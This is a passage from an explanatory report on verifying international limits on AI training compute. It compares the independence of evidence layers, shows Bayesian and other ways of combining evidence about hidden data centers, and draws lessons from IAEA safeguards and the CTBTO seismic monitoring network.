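3. analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running samples of the declared work
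4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence activities

The researchers call these layers "largely independent". They listed the methods they judged plausibly robust and grouped those with similar assumptions and drawbacks into layers, avoiding overlap as far as they could. They based their judgments on published research and 18 expert interviews. This is a sensible way to find methods that work differently, but it does not measure how often they would fail together. Nobody could have measured this, because many of the technologies did not exist yet.

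#### The chip vendor

A vendor helping the inspected party could weaken the security features in its chips, which would defeat the first layer. It could also undermine the sensor layer by understating how fast the chips are. The declared run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations should have taken 34.7 million chip-hours. If the chips were 25% faster than advertised, the run would take only 27.8 million, leaving 6.9 million chip-hours for undeclared work that would not appear in the accounts. To guard against this, the verifier could compare the chips with known ones or scan their circuits.

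Re-running the declared work has a related problem, because the verifier may want to use the same model of chip as the inspected party, and a backdoor in that chip could corrupt the results. Baker and colleagues suggest having the inspected party convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. Emulating the untrusted chip in software would be another check, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which makes it practical only for tiny samples.

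Network taps also depend on the vendor, because engineers would have to modify proprietary hardware to record all the traffic between chips, and some of that hardware comes in the same package as the chip. Taps farther from the chips would capture only part of the traffic. Baker and colleagues think such taps might serve more as a supplement to re-running than as an independent guarantee, in which case the second and third layers would depend on the same test.

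#### The host government

The inspected party's government controls access to buildings and employees. If it openly refuses access, the verifier at least knows that something is wrong, so quiet interference is more dangerous. For instance, a false staff list could keep the people who know about a violation out of both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, sorts ways of finding hidden data centers by what they require. A foreign state can use some of them without permission, but others need access to the host's airspace or help from its electricity companies. If those companies take orders from the host government, their records add little to its own declaration. A state could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors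 on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

#### Knowing where the chips went

The technical layers overlap most in how they deal with hidden sites. The on-chip method stops a chip from doing forbidden work, but it can help only after somebody finds the chip factories, and perhaps older data centers, probably by non-technical means and satellite images. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it only partly redundant with the other layers.

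They propose tracing chips from the factory for the tap layer and putting similar locks on whole servers for the sensor layer. They add that either method would work for either layer, since neither needs a network tap or a power meter to find a site. All three technical layers therefore depend heavily on knowing where chips are made and where they go. A secret factory or a large stock of untraced chips could defeat all three at once.

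#### Loyal staff

A small group of carefully chosen and closely watched people could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews. A foreign agency would also have difficulty recruiting a source in such a group. But intelligence agencies can intercept messages and break into computers too, so the sixth layer is more independent of the fourth and fifth than those two are of each other.

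#### One tip behind every search

Suppose the verifier receives tips about half of all hidden sites. Three search teams each have an 80% chance of finding a site after a tip and no chance without one, so each finds 40% of sites overall. If their results were independent, the three teams would together find 78% of sites. Instead they find slightly less than 50%, because all three miss every site without a tip.

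A tip can also make the teams agree when they shouldn't. Analysts who had heard Curveball's story found ways to reconcile it with satellite images that contradicted it. The verifier could reduce this risk by having some analysts examine the images without knowing about the tip, and by searching some places at random.

#### One planner

A government can plan to evade every layer together, so missed violations can be coordinated in a way that ordinary equipment failures are not. It can wait to cheat until it has a loyal team, a stock of untraced chips and a way around the sensors. Actual violations would therefore tend to be ones that all the layers are bad at detecting, and staged tests would overestimate detection rates. Baker and colleagues suggest that experts openly vet some of the checks while the verifier keeps others confidential, which would mean a state could never be sure that it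 had planned for everything.

It is fair to count six methods, but they provide fewer than six independent chances to catch a violation. The technical layers and the human ones are probably the most independent of each other, though even a technical check needs the right people to install and guard it.

### Redundancy and coverage

*Redundancy* means that several streams can detect the same cheating route. *Coverage* means that at least one stream can detect each route. The table shows what the four streams can contribute on each route.

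| Evidence stream | False report | Forbidden run inside a declared one | Secret use of a known site | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip reports, with taps and re-running | Potentially strong; attestation alone is weak | Limited; requires checks on the training itself | Potentially strong; work that leaves no record is a gap | Almost none |
| Power and heat | Useful if the state claims idle chips or inference | Weak | Strong for supposedly idle chips | Limited; small or disguised sites may escape |
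| Supply records | None | None | Little; they show how many chips should be there | Important, but older and unrecorded chips are a gap |
| Insiders' reports | Possible | Possible, but few people need to know | Possible | Possible, and more people are likely to know |

Every column has at least one useful entry, so the four streams provide coverage in principle, but redundancy varies much more between columns. Chip reports and power readings can both expose secret use of a known site, in fairly different ways. The power total does little to expose a forbidden run inside a declared one until the verifier has re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it takes. Both technical streams then depend on that re-run, and there may be only a handful of insiders who could back them up.

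The hidden-site column has three useful entries but leaves a lot of uncertainty. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest could probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have up to about a million chips, 100 times the 10,000 in the 90-day run. According to the survey, a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but the possibility cannot be ruled out.

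### The weakest route

Because a state can choose how to cheat, a system that detects 95% of violations at declared sites but only 40% at hidden ones has an overall detection probability of about 40%, not the average of 67.5%.

A new stream of evidence would therefore help most at hidden sites. If the stream were independent and caught half of violations, using it there would raise both detection at those sites and overall detection from 40% to 70%. Using it at declared sites would raise detection there from 95% to 97.5% but leave overall detection at 40%.

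The obvious objection is that a state might accept a greater risk to avoid the cost of a hidden site. To see when it would, let *G* be what the state gains from an undetected violation, *L* what it loses if caught, *d* the detection probability and *c* the cost of the route. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − d) × G − d × L − c

If *G* and *L* are both 100, a hidden site is worth building only if it costs less than 20. If it costs more, the state does better to keep the agreement than to cheat at a declared site, where the expected value is −90 even if cheating costs nothing. In general, cheating at a declared site with 95% detection is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss. A high cost for hidden sites may therefore deter the state from cheating without making declared sites attractive.

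The objection is stronger when the routes have similar chances of detection. With the same gain and loss, a state determined to cheat would choose a route with an 85% chance of detection over one with an 80% chance if doing so saved more than 10. Costs can also change. A state that had thousands of untraced chips when it signed the agreement would already have paid for much of its hidden site.

A state might also split a run between routes, since smaller pieces are harder to detect. If the pieces still carried the full 95% and 40% risks independently, the verifier would catch the state 97% of the time. But if the risks fell to 20% and 15%, the combined risk would be 32%, lower than the 40% risk of using the hidden site alone. Baker and colleagues note that the result also depends on how the detection chances are correlated. A shared weakness in detection would help the state further, since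 both pieces would be more likely to escape detection together.

### Conclusions under pessimistic assumptions

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from four assumptions that make verification harder. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computation more powerful. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even this work in detail.

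They still conclude that states could verify rules on computation in data centers within a few years, though not today. A crash program covering a few important data centers might take about a year, and a more robust system one to three years of intense effort. These estimates are encouraging for declared sites under the example agreement, but they depend on political will that no government has yet shown.

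Harack and colleagues trust human evidence less than Baker and colleagues do, although Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports. Where the stakes are high, Harack and colleagues expect a state to keep its secrets among loyal people or threaten potential whistleblowers and their families. They would use insiders' reports as a parallel source but would not let an agreement depend on them. Baker and colleagues count human evidence as three of their six layers, but concede that its effectiveness is unclear. The more cautious view seems right for a secret government project, where a state can choose everyone involved. It is less convincing for a large hidden site that needs outside builders and suppliers.

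Both groups expect a cheater to look for the weakest point. Harack and colleagues warn, for example, that stronger hardware protection may lead a state to rely more on cyberattacks. They also doubt that satellites and spies could verify such rules without the inspected party's cooperation, because the size of a data center does not show what it computes. They would use this evidence mainly to check whether declarations are true and complete.

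States could run two proposed technical systems in parallel at declared sites. One uses the confidential-computing features of existing chips, and the other uses new network hardware to record hashes of the data passing through. The proposal describes the two as independent because they have "different roots of trust", meaning that they rely on different hardware to authenticate the records. That would protect the verifier against a flaw in one type of chip. But both systems need the same kind of neutral data center to check the records, as well as sound cryptography and continuous monitoring of the equipment. A failure in any of these could affect both systems, and neither would find a hidden site.

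Harack and colleagues also separate *parallel verification*, in which each mechanism can catch a violation by itself, from *compound verification*, in which one mechanism protects another. For instance, watching chips from the factory to the data center strengthens their attestation by making the keys used for it harder to tamper with, but the verifier should not count this monitoring as a second, independent check on the work.

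In one example of parallel verification, a state has a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading the other. If the mechanisms are independent, the chance of evading both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If every trick that defeats the stronger mechanism also defeats the weaker one, the chance is 5%, and the weaker mechanism adds nothing.

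## How to combine the evidence into one judgment

A detection probability is the chance of an alarm if a state is cheating. Once an alarm has gone off, the verifier needs the chance that the state is cheating given the alarm. The two can be very different. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives an example in which AI writes 1% of essays. Out of 10,000 essays, a detector flags 95 of the 100 that AI wrote, but it also flags about 500 that people wrote, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written.

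### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts one kind of probability into the other. Let V stand for a violation, C for compliance and E for the evidence. Then

P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) ÷ P(E)

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is hard to estimate:

P(V | E) ÷ P(C | E) = [P(V) ÷ P(C)] × [P(E | V) ÷ P(E | C)]

In words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

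*Odds* are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. *Prior* odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and *posterior* odds are the odds after. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none. A ratio above 1 makes a violation more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, recounts that the statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the "weight of evidence". Evidence that is equally likely with or without a violation has a ratio of 1, and collecting more of it does not help. Scher and Thiergart note a similar problem with some ways of looking for hidden sites, which may not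 distinguish a data center from other underground construction. For example, a new tunnel is weak evidence of a hidden data center in a country that is digging several subway lines.

For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(A) × LR(B given A)

LR(B given A) is P(B | V and A) ÷ P(B | C and A), the likelihood ratio of B for someone who already knows A. If A and B are conditionally independent, this equals the likelihood ratio of B by itself, so the verifier can multiply the separate ratios. But if A is a satellite image and B is a report that an analyst wrote from that image alone, the report adds no evidence beyond the image, so its ratio given the image is 1.

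### A suspected hidden site

Suppose the verifier suspects that a group of warehouses contains a hidden site. Before looking at the evidence, it puts the probability at 2% (all the numbers in this example are invented). It has four pieces of evidence, which it treats as conditionally independent.

| Evidence | Probability if there is a site | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a site so far |
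|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are missing from the registry | 30% | 10% | 3 | 6% |
| The warehouses are unusually hot | 50% | 10% | 5 | 23% |
| An insider reports the site | 40% | 5% | 8 | 71% |
| Chips at declared sites return clean attestations | 99% | 99% | 1 | 71% |

The posterior odds are 1/49 × 3 × 5 × 8 × 1, or about 2.45, which is a probability of 71%. No single piece of evidence would raise the probability nearly that far. The tip alone would raise it from 2% to 14%, and the heat alone to 9%. The clean attestations do not change the odds, because a state with a hidden site would also keep its declared sites in order.

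The ratio of 5 for the heat applies only if analysts found it in a routine survey. If they looked at these warehouses because of the tip, they probably studied them more closely than other buildings, and closer study finds more oddities at innocent sites too. If analysts following up a tip find suspicious heat at 60% of real sites and 30% of innocent ones, the ratio falls to 2, the posterior odds to 48/49, and the probability from 71% to 49%. The thermal image is the same in both cases, so the verifier needs to record why analysts took it.

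### When nobody reports anything

The verifier also has to count evidence that never arrived. If an insider would report a real site 40% of the time, and a false tip would arrive 5% of the time without one, the likelihood ratio of silence is

(1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.63

If no insider reported a site, the initial probability of 2% would fall to about 1.3%. If the verifier had already found evidence of missing chips and heat, silence would lower the probability from 23% to 16%. Silence is strong evidence against a site only when insiders would very likely have reported one. For example, if they would report 95% of real sites, the ratio for silence would be about 0.05.

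Waiting longer may not help much. Five years of silence would have a combined ratio of 0.10 if the years were independent. But the same loyal or frightened people may stay silent every year, in which case the later years add little evidence to the first.

Leaving out silence and other negative results biases the judgment toward guilt, because alarms can only raise the odds. If analysts had also checked the warehouses' power supply and found nothing unusual, and that finding had a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the 71% would fall to 55%.

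### The starting probability

The same evidence leads to different conclusions from different priors. With a combined likelihood ratio of 120, a prior of 0.1% becomes 11%, a prior of 2% becomes 71%, and a prior of 20% becomes 97%. A friendly government and a hostile one could therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about the warehouses.

The prior also has to match the question. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 2% chance that the state has a hidden site somewhere, and 50 places are equally suitable. The prior for any one of them is then 0.04%, and a ratio of 120 raises it to only about 5%. An analyst who uses 2% for the particular warehouses has already assumed that they are more likely than the other places to be the hidden site.

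Rivals tend to choose high priors that the other side is cheating. Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against worst-case thinking in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what nuclear verification can teach AI researchers. Governments find it hard to ignore the worst case when a technology could do great harm. One way to limit the effect of high priors is to report the combined likelihood ratio separately. Each government could then apply its own prior, and both sides would know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about the prior.

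### Other ways to combine evidence

#### Counting alarms

The simplest rule is to act if any stream raises an alarm. A *k-of-n* rule requires alarms from at least *k* of *n* streams. Suppose three independent streams each detect 50% of violations and have a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Alarms required | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.7% |
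| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% |

Negotiators could write such a rule into an agreement in one sentence. Nobody has to state a prior, and neither side can argue about the weights after an alarm. But the rule counts every alarm the same. In the warehouse example, it would treat missing chips plus heat the same as heat plus a tip, although the probability would be 23% in the first case and 45% in the second.

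The false-alarm rates also depend on the streams being independent. If a clerical error set off alarms in all three streams in 2% of honest quarters, the false-alarm rate for two alarms would rise from 0.7% to about 2.7%.

#### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which affect which and a table of probabilities for each fact. For the warehouses, one arrow would run from the hidden site to the tip and another to the heat. A third arrow, from the tip to the heat, would account for the extra searching that lowers the heat's ratio from 5 to 2. Software then applies Bayes' rule to the whole diagram.

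*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) studies a network like this for arms control, based on a design from AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. In its scenario, inspectors must confirm that a closed box contains a nuclear weapon without seeing inside. A device measures the radiation and shows only a green or a red light. The host country supplies a pool of these devices, so it could tamper with them. It could also put a substitute plutonium source in the box. The inspectors choose one or two devices for the measurement and take some of the unused ones away to check for tampering.

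Experiments with a real device supplied some of the probabilities, but the modelers had to choose others somewhat arbitrarily. Beaumont and Huth therefore replaced doubtful numbers with ranges and had a program search for the highest and lowest possible results. Depending on how the host cheated, the probability of finding tampering ran from almost zero to 0.197. It was lowest when the host cheated by using a substitute source instead of tampering with the devices. Beaumont and Huth concluded that the inspectors should also monitor radioactive material entering and leaving the building.

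Some decisions were clear despite the ranges. Examining five spare devices was nearly always better than examining one, and could be better by as much as 31 percentage points. In the extreme cases where one device was better, the difference was at most 7 points. Inspectors could therefore choose five without knowing the exact probabilities.

A network can still give a wrong result if its builders leave out a way to cheat. Beaumont and Huth acknowledge that no model can include every kind of tampering. When builders leave out an arrow, they also assume a kind of independence that may not have been tested. Such gaps are hard to spot in a large network, and some of the tables in this one have thousands of entries.

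#### Dempster-Shafer theory

Bayes' rule requires the verifier to divide all of its belief between "site" and "no site". *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets the verifier leave some of its belief uncommitted.

Suppose a tip justifies putting half of the verifier's belief on "site" and leaving half open, while thermal images justify putting half on "no site" and leaving half open. To combine them, the verifier multiplies the shares for each pair of possibilities. A quarter falls on the contradiction "site and no site", so the verifier discards it and rescales the rest. That leaves a third on "site", a third on "no site" and a third open. The verifier would report that the support for a site is between one third and two thirds, which shows how much is still open, as a single figure of 50% would not.

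Discarding contradictions can produce absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that a building is a warehouse, and another is 99% sure that it is a factory. Each assigns the remaining 1% to a data center. The data center is the only possibility both analysts allow, so the standard rule assigns it 100%, though both thought it very unlikely. Like simple multiplication, the rule requires independent sources. It does not supply a prior, so the result may not reflect how rare hidden sites are unless the verifier adds a prior as a further source.

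#### Structured expert judgment

Where data are scarce, the verifier can ask experts for the probabilities. In a method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organizers know. Those who give accurate and reasonably precise ranges get more weight. In other methods, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own.

The organizers have to assume that skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. That is doubtful here, because nobody has a set of confirmed hidden AI data centers to base the test on. Experts who rely on the same reports are also not independent, and officials from the two states might bias their answers to suit their governments.

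Averaging experts' estimates can hide an important disagreement. Suppose three experts put the likelihood ratio for the insider's tip at 2, 8 and 20. With the other evidence unchanged, the probability of a hidden site would be 38%, 71% or 86%. The verifier should report all three probabilities and ask why the first expert trusts the tip so little.

For the example agreement, a small Bayesian network with ranges seems the best choice. Experts would supply the numbers that nobody can measure. A simple alarm count could still determine when to begin a review.

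### How the nuclear inspectors evaluate a whole state

The IAEA has faced this problem since the early 1990s, when it learned that Iraq had undeclared nuclear activities. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked the facilities that states reported. Under its *state-level concept*, the agency now considers everything it knows about a country together.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes three kinds of information. States provide declarations and accounts, with around 700,000 accounting entries a year. The agency collects its own measurements, camera recordings and samples. The rest comes from open sources, such as trade data and commercial satellite images, and from third parties, mostly other governments.

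Specialists first check each piece of evidence against the others. If one plant reports shipping uranium, the receiving plant should report receiving the same amount. They also compare a state's declared depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centers, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding. If particles on a cloth swipe do not fit the declared work, analysts check for a mislabeled sample, a laboratory error or contamination before questioning the state.

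A *state evaluation group* then checks all the information about its country for inconsistencies and maps the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. In one route that Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues describe in *IAEA Safeguards*, a state diverts uranium from a declared plant, secretly makes it into targets, irradiates them in a declared research reactor, and extracts plutonium at a secret facility. Inspectors can look for each step separately, so they do not have to detect the whole plan at once. The same approach would suit the search for a hidden data center, which needs chips, a building, power and staff.

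The IAEA has recently made this work more uniform. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a procedure finalized in 2024 sets a coverage goal for each route and a performance target for detecting each step. The agency gives more attention to routes that a state could complete quickly with sensitive material. By mid-2025 it had applied the method to 45 states.

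#### Confidence without a number

For declared facilities, the 2014 document gives detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For secret activities, it says only that the agency will specify the level of effort in "more general terms". The agency's most favorable judgment, the *broader conclusion*, is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. A paper published by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says this conclusion requires "sufficiently high confidence" that the state's declarations are correct and complete, but does not put a number on that confidence.

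For 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both its standard inspections and its wider access rules. For another 61, its conclusion covered only declared material.

A third outcome is no conclusion. The agency could not draw one for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, according to a statement by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The verifier should not treat missing access as proof of a violation, as Ukraine's case shows. Conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material, so the agency withheld the broader conclusion, but it found no sign of a proliferation concern, according to another EEAS statement. In terms of Bayes' rule, missing access has a higher likelihood ratio for a violation when the state refuses inspectors than when war keeps them out.

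An earlier finding about Iran shows how the IAEA combines different kinds of evidence. Inspectors found uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared. In June 2025 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had either failed to answer questions about them or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to clean up the locations. After weighing all the available information, the agency concluded that the three places were part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The case was strong, but the conclusion came about two decades after the program ended. A verifier looking for a 90-day training run would need an answer much sooner.

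#### What states have objected to

Russia has led the objections to state-level evaluation. Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that since 2012 Russia and others have asked whether third-party information would make the system biased and subjective. Russia's representative to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov (2014), complained in a speech that the secretariat would use such information and "State-specific factors" to decide how often to inspect each state.

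The agency replied that third-party information is a very small part of what it uses. Some of that information has proved accurate and some has lacked credibility, and the agency begins any follow-up by raising the matter with the state concerned. Russia in Global Affairs describes the dispute over an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israel made public in 2018. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, said the agency took no information at face value.

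The objection is based on a real problem. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that the agency cannot independently verify intelligence, and that it can use intelligence to ask questions but needs other evidence before it acts. A rival government may also have a reason to invent or exaggerate. If such false tips arrived in 20% of innocent cases instead of 5%, the ratio for the warehouse tip would fall from 8 to 2.

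*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, says the agency should rely only on information that it will defend in open debate. It calls state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the agency's board has considered a full report. This rule would protect states from secret accusations, but it would also exclude sources who could not safely be exposed. Excluding the insider's tip without replacing it lowers the probability for the warehouses from 71% to 23%.

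The objection about secrecy inside the agency is easier to answer. Hibbs and colleagues, a group of American and Russian experts, found that the published documents do not explain in detail how evaluation groups reach their assessments or avoid bias. They recommend that the agency describe its process and how it corroborates outside information. Under the example agreement, the two states could agree on the network's structure and input ranges before either was under suspicion.

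### Nobody has measured these ratios for AI

All the likelihood ratios for the warehouses are invented. A verifier couldn't look up real ones, because no agreement exists and so nobody has records of violations and false alarms under one. Intelligence agencies may know more about their own methods, but *How to Catch a GPU* calls their combined ability to find hidden data centers "hard to estimate from public information". Critics could fairly object that 71% is a guess and looks more precise than it is.

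Using ranges shows how serious the problem is. In the table, each row changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | High value | Probability of a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5% | 5% | 38% to 86% |
| Ratio for the missing chips | 1.5 | 5 | 55% to 80% |
| Ratio for the heat | 2 | 8 | 49% to 80% |
| Ratio for the insider's tip | 2 | 15 | 38% to 82% |

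The probability is 11% if all three ratios are low and 92% if all three are high. Varying the prior as well widens the range to between 3% and 97%.

The table still shows the verifier what to investigate next. Apart from the prior, the result depends most on the tip, and the tip's ratio depends on how often false tips arrive. The verifier could report that the probability is about 71% if one innocent case in 20 would produce such a tip, but 38% if one in five would. It should then focus on questioning the informant, since better thermal images would reduce the uncertainty less.

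Researchers can already measure some of the missing numbers, including the denominator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears when nobody is cheating. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for buildings whose average electricity use is almost as high as their peak, because chips that train day and night produce this pattern. Only 6 of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts had it. If a small hidden site on its own meter would nearly always show the pattern, the likelihood ratio is about 130.

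Even this number is uncertain, because the 796 buildings were a convenience sample. In a simulation meant to represent all US commercial buildings, the pattern was so rare that the ratio would exceed 50,000. The state could also put its chips behind the meter of a large factory. Parshall says such a site is not directly detectable, so ordinary-looking meter readings there would be little reassurance.

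The top half of the ratio is how often the evidence appears when somebody cheats, and measuring it requires staged violations. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and *red-team exercises*, in which specialists try to defeat the checks. Suppose a stream raises an alarm in 40 of 100 staged violations and 5 of 100 honest trials. The best estimate of its ratio is 8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19. If the insider's tip had that range, the probability for the warehouses would range from 50% to 86%. Ten times as many trials would narrow the interval to about 6 to 11, and the range of probabilities to about 65% to 76%.

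Staged trials work much better for testing meters and network taps than for testing people. A volunteer who reports a pretend violation risks nothing, while a real engineer might risk prison, so the ratio for insiders' reports will probably remain a matter of judgment. Officials would still have to make that judgment if they avoided numbers. An official who says the evidence "strongly suggests" a hidden site has also assumed something about how often false tips arrive, but the other state cannot see that assumption or challenge it.

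## How the nuclear test-ban system combines its signals

Like an AI verifier, seismologists who watch for secret nuclear tests have to combine weak evidence from different sources. Each day they turn thousands of signals, most of them noise, into a list of events that governments can examine. They can measure many of the rates that an AI verifier would have to guess, because they have recordings of real explosions and new earthquakes to practice on every day.

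### A working network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. It will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. By November 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Until the treaty takes effect, a preparatory commission in Vienna, known as CTBTO, runs the monitoring network. CTBTO reports that the network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

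When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table shows the network's status at the end of 2025, as reported in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified station meets all the technical requirements.

| Kind of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
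| Auxiliary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air | 80 | 73 |

Forty of the radionuclide stations should also measure radioactive gases. CTBTO had installed 32 of these gas systems and certified 26. According to CTBTO, an infrasound station in Antarctica brought the United States close to completing its share of the network in April 2026.

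Each kind of sensor covers a different place where a state might test. An explosion in the air produces strong infrasound and a lot of radioactive material, and one underwater produces clear sound signals. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, therefore expect a secret test to take place underground, where seismic stations work best. The sensors' coverage also overlaps somewhat, because energy crosses from one medium to another. An explosion on a boat makes sound waves in the air and the water, and the waves in the water can turn into ground vibrations.

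### From a vibration to a listed event

Seismic waves from an earthquake or underground explosion reach even the far side of the Earth within about 20 minutes. For each monitoring station, software compares the average strength of the vibration over a short period with its average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a threshold, the software records an *arrival*, with its time, strength and direction. Most arrivals are noise. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that as many as 90% are false.

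CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna then has to work out which arrivals came from the same event, a step that seismologists call *association*. An event at place x and time t should produce an arrival at station i at

predicted arrival time = t + Tᵢ(x)

where Tᵢ(x) is the time the wave needs to travel from x to the station. For each group of arrivals, the software looks for the place, depth and time that make this sum as small as possible:

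Σ (observed arrival time at station i − predicted arrival time)²

If even the smallest sum is large, the arrivals probably did not come from the same event. An event has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), so four arrival times will often fit some event by chance. Each additional arrival tests the grouping. Measurements of direction and strength provide more tests, so three or four stations can be enough.

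The first automatic list comes out an hour after the event and uses the primary seismic stations and the ocean sensors. The data center then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations that may have picked up the listed events. A second list follows after four hours and a third after six. Both also use infrasound, which takes more than four hours to travel 5,000 kilometers.

Human analysts review the third list. They correct arrival times, add arrivals that the software missed, separate events that it merged, and delete events that never happened. Arora and colleagues reported that the automatic system missed nearly a third of the events in the size range that matters, and that about half of the events it listed were false.

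The analysts' corrected list is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the center makes available to member states. The bulletin includes an event only if at least three primary stations recorded signals from it. Like the k-of-n rules for alarms, this minimum excludes false events but also some small real ones. The 2024 bulletin contained 34,849 events, about 95 a day (Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*).

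### Screening out earthquakes

Most events in the bulletin are earthquakes, so the data center scores each one on a few measures that can rule out a nuclear test. The simplest measure is depth. Nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometers down, so an event that clearly happened that deep was not a test.

Another measure compares the magnitude mb, based on the strength of *body waves* that travel through the Earth's interior, with the magnitude Ms, based on the strength of *surface waves* that travel along the ground. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault that may be kilometers long, while an explosion pushes outward from a small space in an instant, so an explosion has a smaller Ms than an earthquake with the same mb. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so an Ms one unit lower means surface waves ten times weaker. Coyne and colleagues called this comparison the most effective measure the center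 used.

One way to write the test is

z = [(Ms − mb) − μ] ÷ √(τ² + σ²/n)

Here μ is the average difference for explosions, n is the number of stations, σ is the random error at one station, and τ is an error that all stations share, such as one caused by unusual rock near the event. A large z means the surface waves are too strong for an explosion. Suppose τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.3. The denominator is then 0.36 with one station and 0.22 with nine, but it never falls below 0.2, however many stations record the event. A compromised chip design would set a similar limit on AI evidence.

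A third measure checks undersea events for the sound of an underwater explosion. A positive score on any one of the three measures screens an event out. The 2024 results are derived from the yearly figures that Villagrán and colleagues published.

| Result of screening | Share of events | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 29.9% | 10,400 |
| Not screened out | 14.4% | 5,000 |
| Too little data to score | 18.0% | 6,300 |
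| Below magnitude 3.5, so not considered | 37.7% | 13,100 |

In a typical year, Villagrán and colleagues expect the center to screen out about 32% of events. The share rises with the size of the event, from about 45% of the smallest events the center considers to 95% of the largest. Screening therefore helps least with small events, and a cheating state would probably keep its test small.

When any one measure can clear an event, adding measures raises the chance of clearing a real explosion. If each measure wrongly cleared 2% of explosions, independently of the others, three measures would clear 5.9% and four would clear 7.8%. The center calculates a fourth score, which compares two types of seismic wave at nearby stations, but does not use it. Working Group B, where member states' experts oversee verification, decided that this score made the center too likely to screen out a real explosion.

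The center could test its measures on ordinary events long before it had to judge a suspicious one. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* reports that the center's prototype tested them on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997. The prototype allowed for the uncertainty in each measurement so that it could screen out events at a chosen level of confidence.

Under the treaty text that CTBTO (2023) publishes, member states make the final judgment about any event, whether or not it is on the screened list. Each state can also have the center apply that state's own screening rules. Subscribers seem to prefer the full reviewed bulletin, which has 117 email subscriptions, to the screened version, which has 15.

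### Waves first, radioactivity later

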